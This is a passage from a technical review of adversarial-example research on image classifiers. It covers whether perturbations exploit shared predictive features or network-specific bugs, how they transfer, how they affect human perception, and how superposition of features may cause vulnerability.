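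The networks tested were also poor examples of how accurate a network can be when it relies on non-robust features. They scored 46.8% and 21.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in 2019, and 49.2% and 38.3% on ImageNet-9, compared with 87.9% and 64.4%. Part of the ImageNet difference may come from the smaller images and the tighter limit on the perturbations. Networks that had learned more non-robust features might have done better on the robustified images, so the low scores on those images do not show that type B features are rare.

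The experiment does not rule out type C features either. On CIFAR-10, the random-target network was 36.8 points above chance on ordinary images and 13.4 points above chance on those rebuilt at ε = 1/2. Artefacts could explain some of the loss, but so could parts of recognisable patterns that gradient descent failed to reproduce. An ordinary network's accuracy also fell on the rebuilt images, from 94.1% to 69.2%. Springer and colleagues conclude only that type C features are not the whole explanation. This is a reasonable reading of the CIFAR-10 figures, although no one in this experiment looked directly for recognisable parts such as noses or whiskers.

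### Are robust features the same in every network?

If one recognisable pattern has many predictive parts, different networks may learn different parts. One network might rely on a dog's nose and another on a different part, but both would have a feature for the whole dog. Springer's group therefore expected robust features to be more "universal", meaning more likely to be shared by networks trained on the same data.

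To test this, they gave robustified CIFAR-10 images to a network with standard training. Its accuracy measures how many of the rebuilt images' features it also uses. It scored 58.3% on images rebuilt with another non-robust network of the same architecture. The score rose to 77.3% at ε = 1/256, peaked at 83.7% at ε = 1/32, and fell to 69.2% at ε = 1/2 and 56.3% at ε = 1. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test with different initial weights.

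The peak supports a narrower claim than the original one, because the features that ordinary networks share most are those of slightly robust networks. The sharing is also mostly one-way. The network trained at ε = 0.5 scored between 9.9% and 18.2% on all the images rebuilt at ε = 1/16 or below, so it made little use of the features that ordinary networks used easily.

Other researchers tested whether robust networks resemble one another. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared four architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that after adversarial training they were insensitive to largely the same changes to an image. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarial training also makes networks trained with different schemes more alike. In 2022 Jones and colleagues proposed more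 generally that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture or initial weights.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this proposal on three datasets with four measures of similarity. On the full ImageNet, representations became more alike as robustness increased, by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four showed a significant trend for ordinary photographs. However, as robustness increased, pairs of networks agreed less often about the class of an ordinary photograph.

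On robustified images, however, agreement increased with robustness, which suggests robust networks rely on overlapping features. Klabunde's group traced the different predictions to the final layer, which turns features into class scores, and found that retraining only that layer made the predictions more alike. The evidence therefore favours partly shared features over a single set that every robust network learns.

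### Perturbations made on slightly robust networks

If networks share features, perturbations should transfer better between them. Springer's group tested this in the first paper by attacking ResNet-50 networks of varying robustness on CIFAR-10, using perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 2. They then tested the perturbed images on ordinary networks of other architectures. Untargeted attacks transferred slightly better when the source network was slightly robust, and best when it was trained near ε = 1/16. Targeted attacks mostly failed to transfer from a source with standard training, but succeeded far more often when the source was trained at about ε = 1/16.

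Their follow-up, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), extended the experiment to ImageNet. The group picked 1,000 photographs, one from each class, gave each a different wrong class as its target, and allowed l-infinity perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the usual benchmark limit. The table shows how often the attacked network chose the target class. ViT and CLIP are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP learned to match images with captions instead of class labels.

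| Network attacked | Source with standard training | Source trained at ε = 0.1 | Source trained at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A transferred label could depend on only a few vulnerable features that both networks share. To check, the group perturbed 990 photographs so that the source network represented each one like a chosen target photograph, and repeated this for ten targets. They measured how closely another network's representation of the perturbed picture matched its representation of the target, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. For VGG16, the average similarity rose from 0.33 with a standard source to 0.53 with a source trained at ε = 0.1, and returned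 to 0.33 at ε = 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.07 to a peak of 0.21, then fell to 0.09.

The rise and fall fit the idea that slightly robust networks share many features with ordinary networks, while very robust ones ignore some of those features. They also suggest that two ordinary networks may have less in common than the 2019 account of transfer implies. The absolute values are harder to interpret because the paper reports no similarity for unperturbed pairs. CLIP's score was already 0.53 with a standard source, although targeted attacks from that source almost never worked on it.

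Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, instead explain transfer by the smoothness of the source network and the similarity of the two networks' gradients. They measure smoothness by how sharply the source network's loss curves around an image, and gradient similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two networks' loss gradients at the same image. Adversarial training makes a network smoother, which helps transfer, but it also turns its gradients away from those of ordinary networks, which hurts transfer. With a little adversarial training the benefit is larger than the harm, but with a lot the harm is larger.

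Zhang's group suspects that gradient similarity falls because adversarial training adds images unlike ordinary photographs. The group also built source networks without adversarial examples, by combining a penalty on the size of the input gradient with a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. Perturbations from these networks transferred better than those from existing methods. Good transfer therefore does not require adversarial training, so the transfer results alone are not strong evidence for shared robust features. The two explanations may overlap, because smoothing a network also tends to make it more robust, as the CURE experiments showed. Springer's comparison of representations is more direct evidence for shared features, but a smoother source could also raise the similarity scores.

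### Can the perturbations sway people?

If perturbations towards "cat" change parts of real cat patterns, people might respond to them a little. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks, after adding a layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a sequence of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could notice these changes, but the changes did not generally affect what they saw in the picture when they had time to look.

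Perturbations could lower accuracy just by making a picture harder to see, so the group included two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. Participants made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the inverted one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and marginal for spiders and snakes. In the other control, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the perturbation's target significantly more than half the time in all three groups of classes, which poor image quality can't explain.

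Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and probably the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) higher with the perturbation than with its inverted copy. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% compared with 8.9%. The group acknowledges that such large perturbations may have hidden parts of the picture that people needed.

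Their other experiments used smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 on the same scale, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two perturbed copies of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both copies showed the same original object, so it couldn't determine the answer. In the most informative version, one copy of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked either which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. A preference for the sharper or cleaner copy would favour the same copy whichever question was asked.

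About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. Averaged over the perturbation sizes, they chose the copy that the networks favoured about 53% to 55% of the time in one experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two. When the perturbation size was only 2, people in the omelette-type experiment chose that copy 52% of the time, still reliably above the 50% expected by chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the expected copy 85.3% of the time. People are therefore sensitive to some of the same information as the networks, but far less sensitive to it.

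Participants also clearly preferred perturbations from a network built on self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use, over those from a convolutional network as examples of the target class. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly with edge strength (0.16). This fits the idea that some perturbations alter parts of visible shapes. It does not show that the altered features are type B, because faint robust features that leaked into the perturbation would sway people in the same direction.

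Two other studies looked for features that people can recognise in the perturbations. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that 87% of participants could identify a network's wrong label more often than chance, even when the attack was confined to a small patch near the edge of the picture. However, the patches were plainly visible. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found recognisable features in perturbations from ordinary targeted and untargeted attacks, and showed that these features fool networks effectively. This second result is closer to what the entanglement hypothesis predicts, because nobody had designed the attacks to produce anything recognisable.

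### Much stronger effects from robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations from ordinary and robust ResNet-50 networks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among the nine animal groups of Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations had l2 lengths of up to 30. Random noise of that length does not stop people from recognising an object, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

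Perturbations of length 30 from a network trained at ε = 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had little effect on accuracy and no measurable effect on which wrong animal people chose.

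This does not contradict the small biases that Veerabadran's group found. People in the nine-way task could give the correct answer, and a preference of a few points between two nearly identical pictures would be hard to detect in that task. But the contrast between ordinary and robust networks is a problem for any strong version of the entanglement hypothesis. Even if an ordinary network's non-robust features are parts of recognisable patterns, changing them by ten times the usual l2 limit for ImageNet doesn't produce anything that people take for the target animal. Type B features could be so small that people ignore them without the rest of the pattern, but then experiments on people can do little to confirm or refute the hypothesis.

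A perturbation of 30 is also large for this field. Spread evenly over the picture, it would change each pixel value by about 20 out of 255. Gaziv's group found that people were about half as sensitive as a second robust network. Of the perturbation sizes the group tried in training, ε = 3 was the most effective, with weaker effects at 1 and 10. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a similar contrast between ordinary and robust networks. It used scans of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found brain-like coding directions only in models based on robust networks, but it did not test what people reported seeing.

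Perturbations within the usual limits may sometimes change the class that people see, too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on one robust system, with changes of at most 8/255, "not infrequently" did this. The observation was informal, but if it holds up, benchmarks are counting some reasonable answers as errors.

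### Robust features are not always the ones people use

The entanglement experiment links non-robust features to robust ones, but it doesn't directly link them to patterns that people recognise. For that further step, Springer's group relied on earlier findings that robust features look more meaningful. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how closely robust ImageNet networks agree with people. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, one classifying a picture as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

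Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with one of the others. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the average over the four had to be about 50%. The two networks always disagreed about a picture, so every answer that matched one counted against the other. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the rest. People weren't just guessing, because the majority answer of the other participants predicted each person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

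It is fairer to compare people with 17 other robust networks that the group had not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary photographs, because the pictures were deliberately unusual and many were far from any photograph that adversarial training would have covered. But robust networks evidently use some features that people don't, and a non-robust feature could be entangled with one of those.

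## Does every adversarial perturbation use a predictive feature?

The fixed-target experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations contain features of real classes. It can't show that all of them do, because a network could learn to recognise cats from a training set in which only some of the perturbations contained features of cats.

Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote to their 2019 paper that their findings do not rule out causes of adversarial vulnerability other than predictive features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. The wording of the 2019 paper still encourages the reading that every perturbation uses a predictive feature, because they call vulnerability "a direct result" of networks' sensitivity to features that generalise well and deny in the title that adversarial examples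 are bugs. Their actual claim requires only that some perturbations use predictive features. They argue that repairing the flaws of particular networks will not end the problem, since a repaired network would still use any feature that helps it predict.

### Perturbations that teach another network nothing

Nakkiran set out to make perturbations without such features. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and another network can learn from the blue. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, f, and ten more from fresh random weights, f₁ to f₁₀. The attack uses projected gradient descent to minimise

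L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where t is the target class and y the correct one. The first term is small when f gives the target label, and the second is small when the other ten networks still give the correct label. A change that makes the picture look more like a plane to all eleven networks lowers the first term but raises the second. The search therefore favours changes that affect only f.

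The table compares this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent. Nakkiran tested transfer on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. The last two columns come from repeating the fixed-target experiment. Accuracy on shifted labels again measures how much the network learned from the visible objects.

| Attack | Fools f | Transfers to a new network | Fixed-target training, true labels | Fixed-target training, shifted labels |
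|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled f almost as often as the ordinary one, but its perturbations hardly ever transferred, and a network trained on them scored below 10% on real images, which is worse than guessing. The perturbations may still have contained faint features that the network ignored because the visible objects were easier to learn. A random-target set largely rules this out, because the visible object there gives no information about the label. When Crawford and colleagues ran that version, they found almost nothing in the perturbations to learn. The new network scored 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.

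Nakkiran concludes that standard attacks find features but that bugs are abundant too. Bugs are abundant in the sense that nearly every image has one nearby, since the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker who makes no effort to avoid features would often find a bug.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said the result further supported their account of transfer. They also argued that ordinary perturbations contain more than a trace of non-robust features, since networks trained on their own fixed-target set relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. That finding holds for their set, but not for every such set. When Nakkiran trained a network on a set with ordinary l-infinity perturbations, it scored higher on the shifted labels than on the true ones, so the visible objects had more influence.

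### A dataset with nothing fragile in it

Nakkiran also built a dataset to show that networks can be vulnerable even when the data contain no non-robust features. Every image is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses only the average brightness would withstand any l-infinity change smaller than 0.9.

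A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels was far more fragile. A change of 0.01 reversed its prediction on almost every test image, although the network had still been robust after one epoch. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network first learns the simple boundary and then has to make its scores change very steeply to fit the wrong labels. The effect requires both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

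This example depends on a stricter definition of a non-robust feature than the 2019 one, which Nakkiran calls vacuous. The 2019 definition counts any function of the image as a feature. For the black and white images, a function could equal the brightness feature on every image the dataset can produce, but have the opposite sign on slightly altered images that the dataset cannot produce. This function is useful and non-robust under the 2019 definition, although it describes nothing about the data. The same construction works for any dataset that has a robust feature.

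Ilyas and colleagues accepted the black and white images as a demonstration that overfitting can cause vulnerability. The demonstration does not establish how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from overfitting.

### How common are adversarial bugs?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. They use the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that fools a network without adding or removing features of the data. Their test assumes that networks with the same design and training data, but different initial weights, learn mostly the same features, so if a perturbation changes a real feature, the other networks should respond to it too.

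For each network they attacked, the researchers trained four more. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities separately for the original image and the adversarial example, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical. They divided this by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. Suppose that typical distance is 0.8 for dogs and cats, and a perturbation that makes the attacked network classify a dog as a cat moves the four networks' average by 0.04. The score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, so the perturbation barely changes the other networks' output. A score of 1 would mean that it changes their output as much as replacing the dog with a real cat typically would.

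The table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.05. The attacks used targeted projected gradient descent with 100 steps.

| Network | l-infinity limit | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| Standard training | 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| Standard training | 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
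| Standard training | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Bugs are thus common among the smallest perturbations and almost absent among larger ones. Crawford's group infers that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, but that gradient attacks tend to alter features when larger changes are allowed.

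The figures for small perturbations are uncertain, partly because they depend on the cutoff. At 1/255, the share of bugs is 23.1% with a cutoff of 0.01 and 64.3% with a cutoff of 0.10. When a network is confident, an image can also move a long way towards the decision boundary before the probabilities change much. Some of the apparent bugs may therefore be weak changes to shared features, like the 2014 perturbations that transferred poorly until Szegedy's group enlarged them. Crawford and colleagues expect the two types to lie on a continuum.

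Another of their tests supports the distinction in the extreme cases. They made perturbations of up to 16/255 with the ordinary attack and with Nakkiran's, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. The classifier still gave the ordinary adversarial examples their target label 95.1% of the time. It gave Nakkiran's examples their target label 3.9% of the time and the correct label 85.7% of the time.

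### What a robustness score mixes together

If there are two types of weakness, a defence may repair one and leave the other. Crawford and colleagues found an example in sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The method raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%.

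Other researchers had suggested that sharpness-aware minimisation makes networks learn more robust features. Crawford's group tested this by searching for the smallest perturbation that fooled one network, using only the gradients of the other four. The perturbation's average l2 length was 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, and 1.61 with adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimisation appears to remove bugs while leaving the features as fragile as before, which robust accuracy alone would not show.

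Attacks at the benchmark limit of 8/255 also test different weaknesses in different networks. Nearly every successful attack of that size on a network with standard training changes features that the other networks share, but about a quarter of those on adversarially trained networks look like bugs. Most networks in robustness rankings have had adversarial training. Testing each perturbation on separately trained copies of the network, as well as on the network itself, would help show which weakness a defence has reduced.

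This also matters for DeepFool and its successors, because they stop at the nearest boundary they find. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training had an l2 length of 0.09, about a quarter of Crawford's 0.38. The networks differ, and a search guided by other networks is bound to need longer perturbations. But the gap suggests that an image's minimal perturbation may often not be the best guide to which features of the data a network uses.

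### Do non-robust features help other kinds of learning?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, about the perturbations that do teach other networks. It compares non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the pattern with the class. A backdoor helps a network predict the labels, but it isn't a real feature of the class. Li's group proposes that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of learning.

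They compared ordinary supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images alone:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture, and different representations to different pictures.
- Masked-image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion adds random noise to a picture and trains a network to remove it.

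The group then used labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's features, and tested the classifier on ordinary images. The table gives the accuracy after training on each constructed set as a percentage of the accuracy after training on the original images. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Kind of learning | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
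|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 79.1% | 43.3% | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Masked-image | 89.6% | 30.7% | 69.1% | 13.4% |
| Diffusion | 83.1% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 14.1% |

The drop for non-robust features is large, but the comparison favours robust ones. The group made both sets much as Ilyas's group made the robustified images and their controls. They put no limit on the changes in the robust set, so those images can visibly show their labelled class. They limited the changes in the non-robust set to an l2 length of 0.5, so those images still look like their random starting pictures. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern and ignore the visible object. Diffusion training also adds noise that could hide the pattern.

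This objection does not explain another result from Li and colleagues, who also extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the other three methods. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under contrastive learning but only 18.71% under supervised learning, even though supervised learning had labels to guide it. Features from the masked-image and diffusion networks also worked best with the method they came from, although the best scores were only 22.19% and 31.08%. Non-robust features therefore seem to depend on the kind of learning.

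Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Part of this gap comes from the attack's objective. When Li's group attacked the contrastive loss in its usual form, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simplified objective, which pushed the perturbed image's representation away from the original's, reduced it to 33.20%. The group accepts that the distinction between the training methods is not absolute.

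They also questioned whether robustified images produce robust networks. With l2 perturbations of 0.5, a supervised network trained on such images scored 15.2% under projected gradient descent but only 3.4% under AutoAttack. However, the AutoAttack score depends heavily on training details. In a separate comparison in the same paper, it was 8.24% without random alterations to the training images and 20.76% with flips, crops and colour changes.

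### Must a real feature pass all these tests?

The backdoor comparison is incomplete because a backdoor stops helping once the attacker stops adding the pattern, whereas the networks trained on fixed-target sets recognised unaltered test photographs. Those networks must therefore have learned something that occurs in real members of the classes.

A feature can be real even if another kind of learning fails to pick it up. A tiny spot on an X-ray may be a reliable sign of disease, but a network trained to fill in missing patches can leave it out with almost no increase in error. All four methods could also learn the same artefact, so success under all of them would not show that a feature is real. The proposed test is better understood as a measure of how widely useful a feature is across learning methods, which is worth knowing but does not establish whether the feature belongs to the object.

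### Errors on unaltered photographs

A feature can also predict a class on average and still mislead a network about a particular image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for this in ordinary ImageNet photographs by collecting those that a standard network got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. With a pair of ResNet-50 networks, they found 2,140 among 50,000 photographs, or 4.28%. Only the standard network was right on another 10.00%.

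The group attributes the 2,140 errors to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. Removing fine detail from the images corrected 31.8% of the errors. This is weak evidence, because the standard network got all of these images wrong, so changing them could only raise its accuracy. Two standard networks would also disagree about some photographs, even if they were equally robust.

The more informative tests examined how specific the errors were. When the group moved the fine detail of a misclassified image onto another photograph, that photograph received the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Trimming 2% from the edges of every photograph removed 738 images from the set of 2,140 and added 873 others. Sets from different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined images.

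Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine detail causes errors only in combination with the exact layout of the picture. If so, many of these errors are more like adversarial bugs than features that networks share, since they too depend on the particular network and often disappear after a small crop.

### Predictive of what?

The word "predictive" has at least three meanings in these arguments. A feature can predict the labels in a particular dataset, be useful to a particular learning method, or predict what kind of object a photo shows, regardless of who took it. Ilyas and colleagues' definition uses the first meaning, because it averages over the distribution the data came from. Li's group tests the second.

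Suppose we want to tell two species of bird apart in photographs. One photographer took most of the pictures of the first species, using a camera that leaves a faint grid on its images. The first species also has very fine bars on a few feathers. The two species' legs differ in colour, but every photograph is cropped above the legs.

| Feature | Predicts the labels in this collection | Useful to a network that fills in missing patches | Predicts the species in anyone's photographs |
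|---|---|---|---|
| Camera grid | Yes | Yes, because it repeats across the picture | No |
| Fine feather bars | Yes | Hardly, because they cover so few pixels | Yes |
| Leg colour | No | No | Yes, if the legs are visible |

A supervised network could use both the grid and the feather bars, and small perturbations could alter either. Both would count as useful, non-robust features in a fixed-target experiment on this collection. If we also required features to help fill in patches, we would keep the grid and reject the bars, although only the bars relate to the bird.

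Distinguishing features that predict the class in general from artefacts of the dataset requires pictures from another source. The 2019 networks trained on fixed targets did about as well on CIFAR-10.1 as on the original test set, but the people who collected CIFAR-10.1 used the same source and deliberately imitated the original collection, so both sets could contain the same artefact.

Mouton and colleagues tried a larger change, testing the medical networks they had trained on random-target sets with images that had altered contrast, noise, blur or compression. Accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on four of the five datasets but remained high on PneumoniaMNIST. This suggests that many of the features were tied to how the images looked in the original dataset. It doesn't prove that they were artefacts, because blur would hide the feather bars as well as the grid. Tests on images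 from other hospitals and scanners, which the group also recommends, would be better evidence.

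## Do overlapping features inside a network cause the vulnerability?

A feature's fragility may depend on how the network stores it as well as on what the feature responds to in the image. A layer of 512 units has 512 dimensions, so it can hold up to 512 features with directions all at right angles. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in very small networks that an attacker can exploit these overlaps.

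### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features. It can give them directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have the activations a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer contains the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, so

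reading of feature 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

When only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers the features perfectly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads as only 0.5, and if all three are active, they cancel out and the layer contains nothing. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. Many features of photographs are sparse. For example, most photographs don't contain a zebra or a trombone.

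In a larger layer, the individual overlaps can be much smaller, but there are many more of them. Suppose a network's readings for a photograph are 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". A hundred other features overlap slightly with the "cat" direction, with dot products of 0.1 or −0.1, and another hundred overlap similarly with the "dog" direction. An attacker moves each of the 200 features up or down by 0.06, choosing the direction that raises the "cat" reading or lowers the "dog" reading. The "cat" reading rises by 100 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.6, from 0 to 0.6, and the "dog" reading falls by the same amount, from 1 to 0.4, so the network now labels the picture "cat". None of the 200 features needs to be related to either animal. If each feature had instead moved up or down by 0.06 at random, each reading would typically have changed by only 0.06.

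This is Goodfellow's arithmetic applied to features instead of pixels. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of features per dimension. If k directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, the squares of one direction's dot products with all k of them, including itself, add up to k/m. For the three features this is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3/2. With a fixed l2 budget for changing features, an attacker can move one feature's reading √(k/m) times as far by changing the overlapping features together as by changing that feature alone. This ratio is about 1.2 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20.

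### Toy networks with 100 features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Their toy networks receive 100 features, squeeze them into 20 units and try to rebuild them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

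Such a network stores more features when the features are sparser. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity, then searched for perturbations that maximized the error in the reconstructed features, with an l2 limit of 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

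Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. When they compared one robust network with one non-robust network, the mean interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict. They suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

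A simple alternative explanation for these toy results is that networks with less superposition may be harder to attack partly because they respond to less of the input. A network without superposition has room for only 20 of the 100 features, and an attacker gains nothing by changing a feature that the network ignores.

The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct. Nobody can list the true features of an ImageNet network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long list. Autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time rebuilt a ResNet-18's activations more accurately if the ResNet had been adversarially trained. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. Adversarial training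 might, however, make a network ignore fine detail, so that its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap less.

They also counted the autoencoder's active directions. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images perturbed by projected gradient descent. An attack that works through interference should raise this count. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need more directions to describe any unusual activation. The fast gradient sign method also raised the count only to 128.

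Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. In the ResNet, they showed only that adversarial training changes their proxy for superposition.

### Predicting the attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026; first version October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a task with a known rule for the correct label. Each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix E, then scores each class c by the dot product of the result with a direction w_c. Because the group could recompute the correct label after every perturbation, they counted an attack as a success only if the network's answer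 changed and the correct label did not.

To push an input from class j to class t, an attacker has to raise the score gap (w_t − w_j) · Ex. The gap is linear in x, so the best perturbation of a given l2 length points along

Eᵀ(w_t − w_j).

Each entry of the input therefore changes in proportion to how much its class's direction overlaps with the difference w_t − w_j. Evidence for a third class also changes if that class's direction overlaps with this difference.

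Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to this prediction. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. The close match is unsurprising, because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the score gap, and the attack follows gradients.

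The control without compression is more informative. When m equalled k, the network learned class directions at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation size. With enough dimensions, the network can learn the rule exactly, so any change that alters its answer also alters the correct answer. The control shows that compression causes the vulnerability in this task. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because no image classifier has learned the exact rule, however many dimensions it has.

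Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, though not necessary. The three directions at 120 degrees are an exception. In the group's task, three classes stored this way would have the scores

1.5a₁ − 0.5S, 1.5a₂ − 0.5S and 1.5a₃ − 0.5S,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the amounts of evidence and S is their sum. The interference lowers every score by the same amount, so the class with the most evidence still wins and no attack can succeed. An attacker needs overlaps that are unequal. The group makes a related point when it notes that two networks with the same amount of compression can be open to entirely different perturbations.

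### Why the arrangement of features affects transfer

The same task suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks arrange the classes in the same way except for a rotation, every overlap is the same in both networks, and so are the best perturbations. Stevinson's group therefore used seven classes in two dimensions, varied how strongly the data constrained the arrangement, and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

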